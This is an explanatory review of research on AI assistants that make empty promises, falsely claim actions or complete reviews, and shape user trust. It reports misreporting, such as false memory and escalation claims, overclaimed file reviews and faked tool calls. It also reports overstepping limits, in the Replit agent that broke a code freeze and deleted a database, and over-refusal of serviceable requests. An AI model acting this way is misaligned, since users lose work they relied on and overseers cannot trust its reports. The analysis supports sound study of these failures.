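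The models made the most false action claims about memory, writing in 10.4% of replies that they had saved something when they had not. Llama saved a memory in 62.8% of its replies and made false claims in 2.0%. The other three models each saved one in fewer than 20% of replies and made false claims in between 10.9% and 15.7%, so they seem to have claimed to save a memory instead of calling the tool.

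A model that was cautious without tools could be unhelpful with them. Qwen, which failed least often without tools, wrongly refused 15.0% of the requests that it could have served with the scheduler. Gemma wrongly refused 9.3% and Llama 0.5%. Llama used the scheduler most readily, as Tang and colleagues say. They also describe it as the model that promises most freely without tools, but Ministral made promises in 52.2% of its replies without tools, against Llama's 46.4%. When Ministral had the scheduler, it used it in fewer than half of its replies. Four models are too few to show that models that promise freely without tools also use tools readily when they have them.

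### Promises on behalf of colleagues

The support agent failed less often than the general assistant. Without tools, it failed in 30.6% of its replies and declined in 57.8%, while the general assistant failed in 45.9% and declined in 41.2%. Tang and colleagues suggest that a support role "comes with a script for saying no". This is plausible, since customer-service text contains many polite refusals, but they did not test it.

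Without tools, 27.3% of the support agent's promises were that a colleague or a team would act, compared with 1.3% of the general assistant's. The underlying models and the requests were the same, so the difference must come from the role. Two sentences in the system prompt, which named a company and listed what its customers need help with, were enough to make the models promise action by staff who did not exist. Pretraining on human text would explain this well, because people who speak for a company have colleagues.

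When the support agent could open tickets, this type of empty promise no longer appeared in the results. The agent used a ticket or an escalation in 23.9% of its replies. The simulated staff always act on a ticket, but real staff may not. If an agent falsely reports an escalation, the staff have nothing to act on.

### A larger model

Tang and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, the model that did the labelling, under the same 20 conditions. As a general assistant without tools or information about its runtime, it failed in 4.4% of replies, about a tenth of the small models' rate, and declined in 81.6%. It made no false action claims in its 5,860 replies across all conditions.

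With a scheduler, the model failed in about 3% of replies and left 1.2% of its promises unanchored. It backed only 34.8% of the replies with a call, a smaller share than any of the small models. In another 36.5%, it mostly asked a question first, so some of the reminders might have followed in the next turn.

The comparison with the small models is not controlled. GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own replies, and a model may be lenient with its own phrasing. Human annotators labelled only replies from the four open-weight models, so no human labels exist to check the 4.4% against. The settings also differed. The small models ran with reasoning switched off and a fixed temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. OpenAI's interface allowed neither, so GPT-6.1 Sol ran at its default temperature and lowest reasoning effort.

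These differences are unlikely to produce a tenfold gap by themselves. The study's conclusion that the behaviour "tracks model quality" is harder to accept, because it rests on a single large model, and the largest of the four small models did worst. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-6.1 Sol specifically not to make such promises, in which case another company's equally capable model could do worse.

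### How far human readers agree

The two annotators labelled 300 replies from the main experiment. In half of these, the automatic checker had found a promise or a false claim. The annotators did not know which model had written each reply or how the checker had labelled it. Because they agreed almost perfectly, their labels are a reasonable standard for judging the checker.

The checker found 92% of the replies that the annotators considered failures, but the annotators agreed with only 69% of the failures it flagged. The 45.9% is therefore probably too high. Tang and colleagues give a conservative lower bound of 31.5%, which discounts the checker's false alarms without adding the failures it missed. For Qwen, the best of the small models, the lower bound is 24.3%.

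Both bounds are roughly 0.69 times the measured rate, which assumes that the checker raises false alarms equally often for every model and setup. This is doubtful, because the checker agreed with the annotators on whether a promise was feasible fairly well for Llama and Ministral (a kappa of 0.77 and 0.74) but much less for Qwen and Gemma (0.42 and 0.40). The pooled 31.5% is so more trustworthy than the bound for any single model. Chance variation between runs is a smaller worry, even though each model answered each request only once per condition. An earlier pilot on 60 other requests, with three replies to each, gave 47.9%.

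The choice of requests raises a larger doubt. Averaged over both roles, 51.7% of replies to the template requests failed, compared with 26.2% for the voice commands and 12.0% for the customer-support messages. About one reply in four failed on the requests from real collections. The same discount for false alarms lowers the rate for the voice commands to 18.0%.

Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to the types of request rather than the wording. They needed templates for all of the later deliveries and nearly all of the memory requests, the two types that draw the most promises. This probably explains most of the gap, but the data cannot confirm it because almost no memory requests came from other sources to compare with the templates. The 82.0% might have been lower if the requests had been worded the way people actually mention an allergy or a preference. The rate for the collected requests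 is the best choice for a single cautious figure.

### Ordinary conversations

WildChat contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, earlier OpenAI models that ran without tools and so could not keep any promise to act later. Tang and colleagues drew about 50,000 English exchanges from it and left out 630 from users who had connected the model to software that executed its commands.

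To save effort, they labelled every reply containing a phrase such as "I'll" or "let you know" (6,569 replies) and a random 1,994 of the rest. From these they estimated 2.7 empty commitments and 0.3 false action claims per 1,000 turns. Human reviewers checked 49 of the detected commitments and confirmed only 7, which lowers the estimate to about 0.39 empty commitments per 1,000 turns, or one in roughly 2,600.

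The correction is uncertain because there were only 49 cases to check. The study's interval for the share of genuine cases runs from 7.1% to 26.7%. This uncertainty alone means the rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7 per 1,000. The detector may also have missed an unknown number of promises.

The benchmark's failure rate is around a thousand times higher than the rate in the logs, but the two are compatible because they measure different things. The benchmark estimates how often a model fails when somebody asks it to do something later, while the log rate is the share of all messages that lead to such a failure. The log rate is therefore roughly the benchmark rate multiplied by the share of messages that contain such a request. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had failed on 31.5% of these requests, like the small models at the lower bound, one or two requests in every 1,000 messages would be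 enough to produce the corrected rate in the logs. People mostly asked these chatbots for text, which is also why a search for benchmark requests in the same logs found none.

The calculation leaves out promises that nobody asked for. The editor in the TechRadar article wanted a spreadsheet, and ChatGPT turned the request into a job for later. All the users in the benchmark ask for later action themselves, so it doesn't test this case. A model that reliably declines to set reminders might still put off a long transcription, so even GPT-6.1 Sol's 4.4% is weak evidence of how that model would have handled the nine photographs.

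Neither study gives a rate for the products people use today. The logs predate ChatGPT's scheduler, and users who know about such features will ask an assistant to do something later more often than users did in 2023. The share of risky requests has therefore probably grown, but larger models may fail on fewer of them, and it is unclear which change matters more. The benchmark's setup is closest to that of a business running a small open-weight model with few tools and a short system prompt. Its results apply less to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which combine several tools and hold conversations with many turns.

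Counting empty promises in new chat logs would also be harder. In the WildChat logs, any promise to remind somebody was empty, so the text alone was enough to identify one. An assistant with a scheduler may keep the same promise, and a researcher can tell only if the log records tool calls as well as text.

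## Promises to fix a mistake and not repeat it

A promise not to repeat a mistake is easier to check than a promise to send a reminder, because the assistant may break it in its next reply. A user who is promised a reminder has to wait until the next morning to find out whether the assistant set it.

Suppose a user is writing a programme of events and wants the dates written with the day before the month. The assistant writes 07/04 for the fourth of July. She complains, and it replies, "You're absolutely right, and I apologise. I'll put the day first from now on." The next two lists are correct. They then spend an hour on the venue and the budget, and when she asks for a final list, the assistant puts the month first again. She complains and gets much the same apology. The next morning, in a new chat, the assistant makes the mistake a third time.

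### What a correction changes

Her complaint only added a few words to the conversation and did not change the model's weights. Those words make the model more likely to put the day first, because the text it is continuing now contains a request to do so, a promise to do so and, later, two lists that do so. The promise therefore helps a little, because it repeats the instruction.

As the conversation grows, the correction makes up less of the text, which still contains the original wrong list, and the runtime may eventually drop the correction. The next morning's chat starts without it unless the assistant saved a note. Keeping the pledge in that chat therefore depends on remembering the correction, and the small models tested by Tang and colleagues failed most often on promises to remember.

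A promise to fix date order is also easier to keep than some, because the model can write dates either way and only needs to be told which to use. Other mistakes come from a lack of skill. If ChatGPT had transcribed the TechRadar editor's nine photographs and misread a name in row 14, pointing this out would have fixed that row without making the model better at reading dense tables. An assistant that then says "I'll be more careful with the rest" is promising an improvement that the correction does not supply, although it might still catch some errors by checking its work again.

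### Agreeing to a procedure and bypassing it

A model can also break a promise in the same turn that it makes it. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) studied instructions about how to do a job, such as opening each file individually instead of processing them all at once. Such instructions matter to an auditor, for example, who may have to show that somebody looked at every document.

In the main experiment, Shin gave each model 50 files to check, which it could open one by one or handle together with a batch tool. The software recorded every tool call, so Shin could compare how often the model agreed in its text to follow the procedure with how often the log showed that it had done so. Shin calls the first rate minus the second the Compliance Gap. The whole study covers 2,031 sessions.

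Six models ran ten sessions each under the default wording: OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller version GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small 24B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. No model read a single file individually in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and bypassed it every time. All six models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

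Claude had a tool for opening single files, so its pledge was a broken promise rather than an empty commitment. A user who read only the text would not have known that Claude had broken it.

It is not entirely clear what the default sessions asked for. Shin gives the default wording as "check these files" and lists an explicit ban on batch reading as a separate condition. If the default prompt contained nothing more specific, using the batch tool broke no instruction, though Claude's ten agreements suggest that there was one to agree to. The explicit ban is a clearer test. With the ban in place, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini read 100% of the files individually, Gemini 93% and Mistral 90%, but Llama only 10% and GPT-4o none. Four of the six models could evidently read files individually when the prompt banned batch reading.

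Compliance also depended on the task. The models complied in 97% of sessions when told to record a reason for each decision, but in 4% when told to find and mask personal data before analysing a file, even though they had no batch tool that might have led them to ignore the instruction. Shin suggests that training rewards detailed, helpful text, which includes recorded reasons, but does not reward the extra step of masking. This fits the results, but Shin did not test it by varying the training reward.

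The experiment most relevant to the user with the dates is small. Shin interrupted sessions with a single correction, and the model then followed the procedure in all 30 sessions with the default wording. Corrections can therefore work very well at first, but the experiment does not show whether they would still have worked after an hour on another subject.

In a pilot of 24 sessions, Shin also tried to correct two small models by changing their weights, using successful runs from the correction experiment as training examples. Afterwards the models chose the right tool much more often, 67% of the time, but they never finished the one-by-one reading.

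### Whether the gap is inevitable

Shin claims more than that these models broke their word. A theorem in the paper is supposed to show that the gap is "structurally inevitable" when training rewards text without observing behaviour. Write *y* for a model's text and *b* for its actions. The training reward *R*(*y*) depends only on the text, while the user's benefit *U*(*b*) depends on the actions. Shin assumes that the same text can go with different actions. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

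1. Two models that write the same text earn the same reward, even if one opens 50 files and the other makes a single batch call.
2. Some of the models with the highest possible reward therefore serve the user worse than others.
3. Training rewards helpful-sounding text, so models will nearly always agree to a procedure.
4. Their actions will tend towards whatever costs least effort.
5. On average, models will therefore agree to procedures more often than they follow them.

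The fourth step is the weak one. A reward that ignores actions scores the careful model and the lazy one the same, so it favors neither. Shin adds a preference for low-effort actions that is not part of *R*. This preference is plausible and consistent with the experiments, but it is an extra assumption. Without it, the theorem shows only that this kind of training fails to prevent the gap, which is a much weaker claim than that the gap is inevitable.

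The assumption about the reward is also too narrow for many current systems. Shin acknowledges that the theorem does not apply if the training reward takes tool calls into account. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, describe agent training that scores the final state of a task or a judgment of the whole record of actions. The theorem does not cover this kind of training, but the problem may persist, because a single score at the end can still reward a run in which the model skipped a step and claimed to have done it.

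Shin also proves a second theorem, that nobody can detect the gap from text alone. This is close to true by definition, because Shin defines the gap as the part of a model's behaviour that its text does not predict. The theorem leaves open how much of the behaviour the text does predict, which is what a user would want to know.

Shin asked volunteers without special expertise to read the text of 29 sessions and judge whether each model had complied, partly complied or only claimed to. The majority verdict of nine readers, who saw no tool logs, identified none of the 15 compliant sessions. The nine agreed only slightly, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two raters) of 0.130. Guessing among the three categories would identify about five of the 15, so the panel may have been too suspicious rather than merely uninformed. In a preliminary comparison, six language models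 judged the same sessions and were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, with a best score of 60%. The text seems to contain some information about compliance, but not enough to rely on.

Shin is the paper's only author and works at a lab that the paper describes as independently operated. Shin alone designed the tasks, wrote the proofs and interpreted the results, and an outside reader might have caught the fourth step or the unclear default wording. Sole authorship is not a reason to dismiss the tool logs, since anyone could count the entries again.

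### Long conversations and saved notes

Researchers have studied how long a correction lasts less than whether it works at all. Several related experiments suggest that instructions have less effect as a conversation gets longer. Shin cites work from 2024 in which models used the beginning and end of a long text better than the middle. As a conversation continues, a complaint about date order would soon be in the middle. Shin also cites work in which longer inputs lowered accuracy even when the added material was relevant.

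A more recent audit by Venkit and colleagues, cited by Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, covered 2,008 long conversations in which models had to keep up one of 27 assigned characters. None did so reliably. Keeping a character is harder and vaguer than keeping a date format, so this is only indirect evidence about corrections.

Repeating an instruction seems to help. Shin placed the same instruction in the system prompt, the user's message, a tool's description, or several of these at once. Compliance was 26% when the instruction appeared only in the tool description and 65% when Shin repeated it. The prompt's content explained about four times as much of the variation as the placement did. Still, restating a correction before an important request probably helps.

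A saved note could do the repeating for her. Kang and colleagues did not study corrections, but their experiment gives some idea of how much such a note can achieve. They gave three open-weight models a description of a rule-abiding office assistant and three short "memories" of occasions on which it had resisted pressure to cut corners. They then compared the models' decisions with and without this text:

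| Model | Effect of the notes on compliance (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +5.8 | +3.3 to +8.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +1.2 | −2.1 to +4.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −0.2 | −2.9 to +2.3 |

The notes clearly helped only Gemma, which had complied least often without them. The other two models already followed the rules in more than nine cases out of ten, which left little room for improvement. A note with a concrete instruction ("put the day before the month") might also have more effect than a general character reference. Still, the result suggests that a saved correction may not work equally well on every model, and may stop working when the company replaces the model behind an assistant.

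Kang and colleagues also tried telling the assistant, in an added paragraph, that its values had not changed and that it should return to them if it noticed any drift. This made no significant difference to any of the three models. An exasperated user gives a similar instruction when she tells the assistant, after its third mistake, to make sure it never happens again.

Models may also follow a rule less reliably when they find it in a document than when the user states it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave twelve open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. The models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it and in 32.2% when they found it in an internal document. When the researchers also pressed the models to keep going until the job was done, the rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6%.

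A correction typed into the chat therefore has an advantage over one stored in a project file. Lee and colleagues did not test saved memories, which may fall in between, depending on how the runtime presents them to the model.

The violations were rarely due to ignorance. With the added pressure, the rule had already appeared in the model's context before 98.3% of the violations of document rules. Lee and colleagues had another model read a sample of the transcripts, and in 87 of 98 such violations the agent had first written the rule down in its reasoning. An assistant that repeats a correction back to the user has shown that it received the correction, but it may still not act on it.

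### Pledges that models mostly keep

The main results of Kang and colleagues, published in November 2026, are much milder than the 0% in Shin's default sessions, which could suggest that a model's pledge is worthless. Before each task, the researchers asked the assistant how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then described a situation at work with several possible decisions, sometimes with an urgent deadline or a manager who wanted the rule ignored. After the assistant chose, they challenged its choice and recorded its final decision. The three models completed 5,760 runs across all conditions, using 96 tasks from 12 regulated fields.

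Another model scored each pledge from 1 (would bend the rules readily) to 5 (would never break them). Every pledge scored 4 or 5. In the standard condition, Gemma then broke the rules in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in 6.2%.

Several differences could explain why these rates are so far from Shin's. Kang and colleagues used newer models and put the rules in the system prompt, where models tend to give them weight. Their assistants only had to pick an option from a list, and picking the compliant one took no extra effort. Shin's models had to open 50 files when a single call would do. A pledge is probably least reliable when keeping it means tedious work, and repeated corrections often concern that kind of work.

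The low violation rates do not show that the pledges had any effect, because every run began with one and the study has no comparison group of models that went straight to the task. The pledges also do not help predict violations, since the models that went on to break a rule promised as firmly as the others. Kang and colleagues make this point too, and add that a more specific question might have separated the models better. For example, an assistant could answer wrongly if asked, "What will you do if your manager says the second signature isn't needed?"

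### Claims that the work is now complete

After correcting an assistant, a user usually wants to hear that it has fixed the mistake. If the user complained that it skipped some files, the natural reply is "I've now gone through all of them." This is a claim about work already done, and the assistant's tool record can show whether it is true.

In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues published OverclaimBench, a test of such reports. It measures how far a user can trust the agent's claim, although it does not involve an earlier complaint. They gave agents five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service with 100 files or checking 240 mathematical proofs, and asked them to say how they had scoped the review. They chose jobs that fit into the context window of every proprietary model in the test, so a lack of space cannot explain a missed file. Twelve models completed 1,140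 runs. Eight were proprietary models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, running in their companies' own command-line tools, and four were open-weight models running in Anthropic's Claude Code.

The test of whether an agent had looked at a file was very lenient. A file counted as "touched" if a tool had shown the agent, or a subagent to which it had passed part of the job, at least one line that appeared in no other file. A search that returned one such line was enough. An agent could therefore touch every file without reading much, and 17.8% of the runs that passed the test had covered less than half of the lines.

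Even so, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of these runs, the final response was misleading because it claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The table shows all four outcomes and how often the agents missed the defects the researchers had planted in the files.

| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
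| Left files out and said so | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files out and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files out and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file. The difference came from how much they had read, not from the claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. A false claim of completeness is harmful because it gives the user a reason to stop looking.

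The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects. The comparison between the rows is not entirely fair, because many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. An agent that admits a gap is still preferable to one that says nothing, because a user who learns that the assistant skipped half the files can ask it to review them or read them herself.

Every model gave misleading responses in most of its incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok 4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim but usually didn't mention that its work was incomplete. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents, many more runs covered every file, and explicit false claims fell from 34.5% to 16.3% of all runs. But the agents were no more candid when runs were still incomplete, and the share of misleading responses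 in those runs rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

These rates do not carry over to everyday requests. Smyth and colleagues tested only five jobs, which they made large and tedious because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also had a language model classify the final responses, although the count of touched files came directly from the tool records. *How coding agents fail their users* (2026), which Smyth and colleagues cite, found the problem in real use too. Across 20,574 coding sessions, inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes in which an agent went against what the developer wanted.

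### Explanations after the fact

Users often ask an assistant why it made a mistake, and the answer tends to sound like a confession. In the best-known example, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with the AI agent of the programming platform Replit and posting about it on X. Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything. By his account, it deleted the app's live database anyway.

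When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had panicked. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the data. He tried the rollback and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post, called it unacceptable and said the company had backups. Lemkin later complained that the agent had broken the freeze again.

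The agent's statements to Lemkin do not all deserve the same trust. An agent's record of its commands is normally part of its context, so it can report that it ran a deletion command, and the user can check this against the log. But an agent may have no information about whether the platform keeps backups. Replit's agent was as confident about backups as about everything else, and a less persistent user might have given up on data that was still there.

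"I panicked" is the hardest explanation to assess. People write this after breaking something under pressure, and a model trained on human text can produce it whether or not anything in the model resembles panic. The user cannot check the claim or use it to fix anything. It would be more useful to say that no barrier separated the agent from the live database, because somebody can build one.

Smyth and colleagues describe a similar failure on a smaller scale. They gave a model a single file containing a faulty mathematical proof and asked it to sign off on it. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step correctly, without noting the change, and then approved the proof. It also wrote that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step was justified, although the faulty step visibly had no justification. The model's account described the proof and the review that one would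 expect.

A tool log is better evidence than any of these accounts, but it can be faked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. Smyth and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later examined about 1,300 transcripts and found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96. That case was extreme, and the agents seem to have expected somebody to inspect the record. For an ordinary user who wants to know whether a file still exists, checking the file system is more reliable than reading the apology or the log.

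### Warmth and accuracy

"You're absolutely right, and I apologise" is warm as well as agreeable, and the warmth could be part of the problem if training a model to sound friendly also makes it less accurate. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) summarises an experiment on this at the Oxford Internet Institute. The researchers trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, to sound warmer and more empathetic. They then compared the warm versions with the originals on medical questions, false claims and conspiracy theories, using more than 400,000 responses.

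The warm versions made 10% to 30% more mistakes and were about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Models trained to sound colder remained as accurate as the originals, so the extra training by itself is unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy.

The effect on agreement was strongest when users sounded upset or vulnerable. People who complain about a repeated mistake are often upset, and they are not always right. A user might insist that the fourth of July falls on a Friday when the assistant has correctly written Saturday, and a warm model would presumably be more inclined to apologise and put the wrong day into the programme. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work by Sharma and others in which assistants abandoned correct positions after mild objections, so an apology is weak evidence that the assistant made a mistake.

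Rocher and colleagues measured factual errors and agreement with false beliefs, but not promises, so their results do not show that warm models make more promises or break them more often. Testing that would require giving the warm and original versions the same corrections and continuing the conversations long enough to count how often each mistake came back.

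## How trust comes to exceed what an assistant can do

A user whose assistant has promised to remind her at nine can still set an alarm on her phone. Whether she does depends partly on how much she trusts the assistant. Trust is her willingness to leave something important to the assistant because she expects the reminder to come. Reliance is what she does, such as skipping the alarm once, and a busy person may do that even though she half doubts the reminder. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish both from dependence, a lasting pattern in which people let a machine do what they would otherwise do or judge themselves. If she stops keeping a calendar because the assistant handles her reminders, she has become dependent on it, and she may lose the habit of planning even if every reminder comes.

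*Trust in Automation* (2004), a standard review by John Lee and Katrina See, describes calibration as the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's abilities tends to produce over-reliance, while too little trust tends to produce under-reliance, where people ignore a machine that would have helped.

### Wrong advice followed, right advice rejected

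In most experiments on reliance, participants see a machine's advice on a question and then give their own answer. Researchers usually measure over-reliance by the share of wrong advice that participants follow, and under-reliance by the share of right advice that they reject. Both measures are necessary because a participant who always follows the advice, or always ignores it, gets a perfect score on one of them.

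Suppose a user asks an assistant 100 yes-or-no questions and it answers 80 correctly. She makes a mistake whenever she rejects a right answer or accepts a wrong one. The table uses invented numbers to compare her decisions when the assistant words its answers plainly and when it words the same answers confidently.

| | Plain wording | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected (of 80) | 20 (25%) | 4 (5%) |
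| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 6 (30%) | 14 (70%) |
| Mistakes in total | 26 | 18 |

The confident wording reduces under-reliance and increases over-reliance. She makes fewer mistakes overall because most of the answers are right: she rejects 16 fewer right answers and follows 8 more wrong ones. She is still worse off if following a wrong answer does more than twice the harm of rejecting a right one. The result also depends on how often the assistant is right. If only 40 of its 100 answers were right and she followed right and wrong answers at the same rates as above, the confident wording would raise her mistakes from 28 to 44.

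A person who follows advice may already have held the same view, so following it does not prove reliance. Some researchers therefore ask for an answer before and after the advice and count how often people switch. For numerical estimates, they can calculate the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

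### How often users expect a promise to be kept

The same two errors occur with promises. A user over-relies when she counts on a promise the assistant will not keep, and under-relies when she sets an alarm even though the assistant's reminder would have come. The first error is usually worse, because a spare alarm takes only a few seconds to set.

A user's trust is calibrated if she expects the assistant to keep its promises about as often as it does. Suppose it makes her twenty promises, ten about the current chat, such as using metric units in the next answer, and ten about the next day. It keeps nine of the first ten and one of the rest. If she gives every promise an 80% chance, she overestimates the assistant by 30 percentage points, since it keeps half of them.

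She could correct this by giving every promise a 50% chance. Her trust would then be calibrated on average but of little use, because she still could not tell which promises need a backup. She lacks discrimination, the ability to expect more of the promises the assistant will keep than of those it won't. Researchers often measure discrimination as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. If she rates all twenty promises equally, she scores 0.5, which is chance. If she rated the promises about the current chat higher than the others, she would score 0.9.

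### Why experience corrects trust slowly

Users could learn this distinction from experience, but they get poor feedback on promises of later work. They may notice a wrong fact at once, but they can only notice a missing reminder after nine o'clock. A customer may never discover that a complaint reached nobody, because it looks the same as a complaint the company ignored.

Excuses make the delay longer, because a user who accepts each new one can wait a long time without learning anything from the wait. Suppose the TechRadar editor had been 80% sure that ChatGPT was working on his spreadsheet, and had thought that a real job would finish within an hour nine times in ten. When no file arrived in that hour, he should have lowered his estimate to about 29%. But ChatGPT then told him that it needed two to three hours. If he believed this, he would expect even a real job to be unfinished, so the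 missing file would no longer be evidence against one and his estimate could stay at 80%.

Success at one task can also lead people to overestimate an assistant's ability at another. An assistant that wrote an excellent letter yesterday may seem likely to manage a reminder today, because almost anyone who can write a good letter can also remember to make a phone call. But an assistant's letter depends on the model and its reminder depends on the runtime, so success at one is poor evidence of success at the other. Ibrahim and colleagues cite several studies in which people struggled to judge how far a language model's performance in one area carries over to another. They also suggest that the range of tasks a model can attempt gives people the false impression that it is competent at everything.

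Users become more careful when they notice that an assistant has misled them. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 people about false or misleading output from ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. They call such output "banal" deception, a term from the media scholar Simone Natale, because it misleads people unintentionally. Respondents most often encountered oversimplified answers (53.64%) and outdated information (42.27%), mainly when they used ChatGPT for research. The more often they thought ChatGPT misled them, the more this affected their view of whether it was worth talking to.

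In the interviews, people described becoming more cautious after finding false information, but some who had started with little trust in ChatGPT came to trust it more once they saw its advantages. Usefulness can therefore raise trust even when accuracy does not improve. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this is. The survey could also miss unkept promises, because people can report only the falsehoods they have noticed, and its categories, which ranged from oversimplification to fabricated stories, did not include such promises.

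### Confident wording and long answers

The best evidence on wording comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 301 people in the United States 40 language model answers each and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

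A model computes a probability for each possible answer, but users do not normally see these probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues treated them as the model's confidence and compared them with the participants' estimates. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The table gives the discrimination scores, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Model's own confidence | Participants' estimates |
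|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but very little of this information reached the participants. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may partly explain this. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence, so they included many that were hard for the models, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right. A participant with a realistic idea of GPT-3.5's usual performance would have looked overconfident on this set. The low discrimination scores are harder to explain this way, because they do not depend on the participants' general level of confidence.

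In the second experiment, another 179 participants read answers that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The answers came with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. For all three models, participants rated confident answers much more likely to be right than hedged ones. Longer explanations also raised their estimates, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a small difference that could be due to chance.

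Readers therefore use length as a cue when they should mostly ignore it, and they may do the same with fluency. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people mistake polish for reliability, and that human raters often prefer answers that sound confident whether or not they are correct. But the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues varied only length and stated confidence, so it cannot separate the effect of fluency from the effect of length.

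Steyvers and colleagues simulated matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as those where "I am not sure" came with an answer to which the model gave a low probability. The participants' estimates became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model. They chose its answer 82% of the time, and when they chose another they were right in 33% of cases, while the model would have been right in 39%.

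A user with an unreliable promise is in a better position, because she can set an alarm without knowing anything about reminders. A warning should therefore change outcomes more for promises than it did for these questions, although nobody seems to have tested this. The wording of the warning also matters. "I am somewhat sure" may describe an answer well, since answers vary in certainty. But a reminder from an assistant without a scheduler will certainly not come, so "I'll try to remind you" would still give the user too much hope.

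Assistants seldom hedge promises such as "I'll remind you at nine tomorrow". Readers take unhedged statements as confident ones, according to research that Ibrahim and colleagues cite. All three models in the experiment are old, and newer ones are right more often, so readers' confidence in their answers may be less excessive now. It is less likely that readers have stopped responding to confident wording.

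### Apologies and corrections

An apology after an error could restore trust that the assistant has done nothing to earn back. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, who argued that a chatbot cannot seriously apologise, have also helped to test how people respond to its attempts. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people read conversations in which a chatbot gave a fictional user named Alice a wrong reservation time, invented a journal article, or suggested nursing and teaching to her because of her sex. They then chose between two apologies, which could be rote (just "I'm sorry"), explanatory (adding a cause) or empathic (dwelling on the trouble the mistake might have caused).

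Overall, people liked explanatory apologies most and rote ones least, but the order depended on the mistake. After the biased career advice, people preferred the empathic apology, and some read the explanation as an excuse. After the invented article, people showed no statistically reliable preference for one apology over another.

These preferences between apologies may have little to do with trust. About half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation, but only 4.5% said it made the chatbot seem more trustworthy. Ashktorab and colleagues asked whether participants would trust the chatbot's next answer, but they compared the replies by type of mistake, not by type of apology. People were more willing to trust the chatbot after the wrong reservation time than after the invented article or the biased advice. The chatbot also fixed its mistake in every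 conversation, so the study cannot show how people respond to an apology without a repair.

In response to the invented article, 14.4% of participants said they believed the AI could improve over time, and 10.3% said so in response to the wrong time. One participant expected the AI to learn from such a simple case and not repeat the error. A correction doesn't change the model's weights, so a user who expects the AI to learn this way would trust a promise to improve more than they should.

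Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested actual corrections. Their 120 participants chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that talked about its favourite food and then made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew later corrected itself for a third of the participants, a web page corrected the claim for another third, and an expert chatbot named Dr. Kerry corrected it for the rest. Participants then rated Drew from 1 to 7.

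| Who corrected the error | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| A web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

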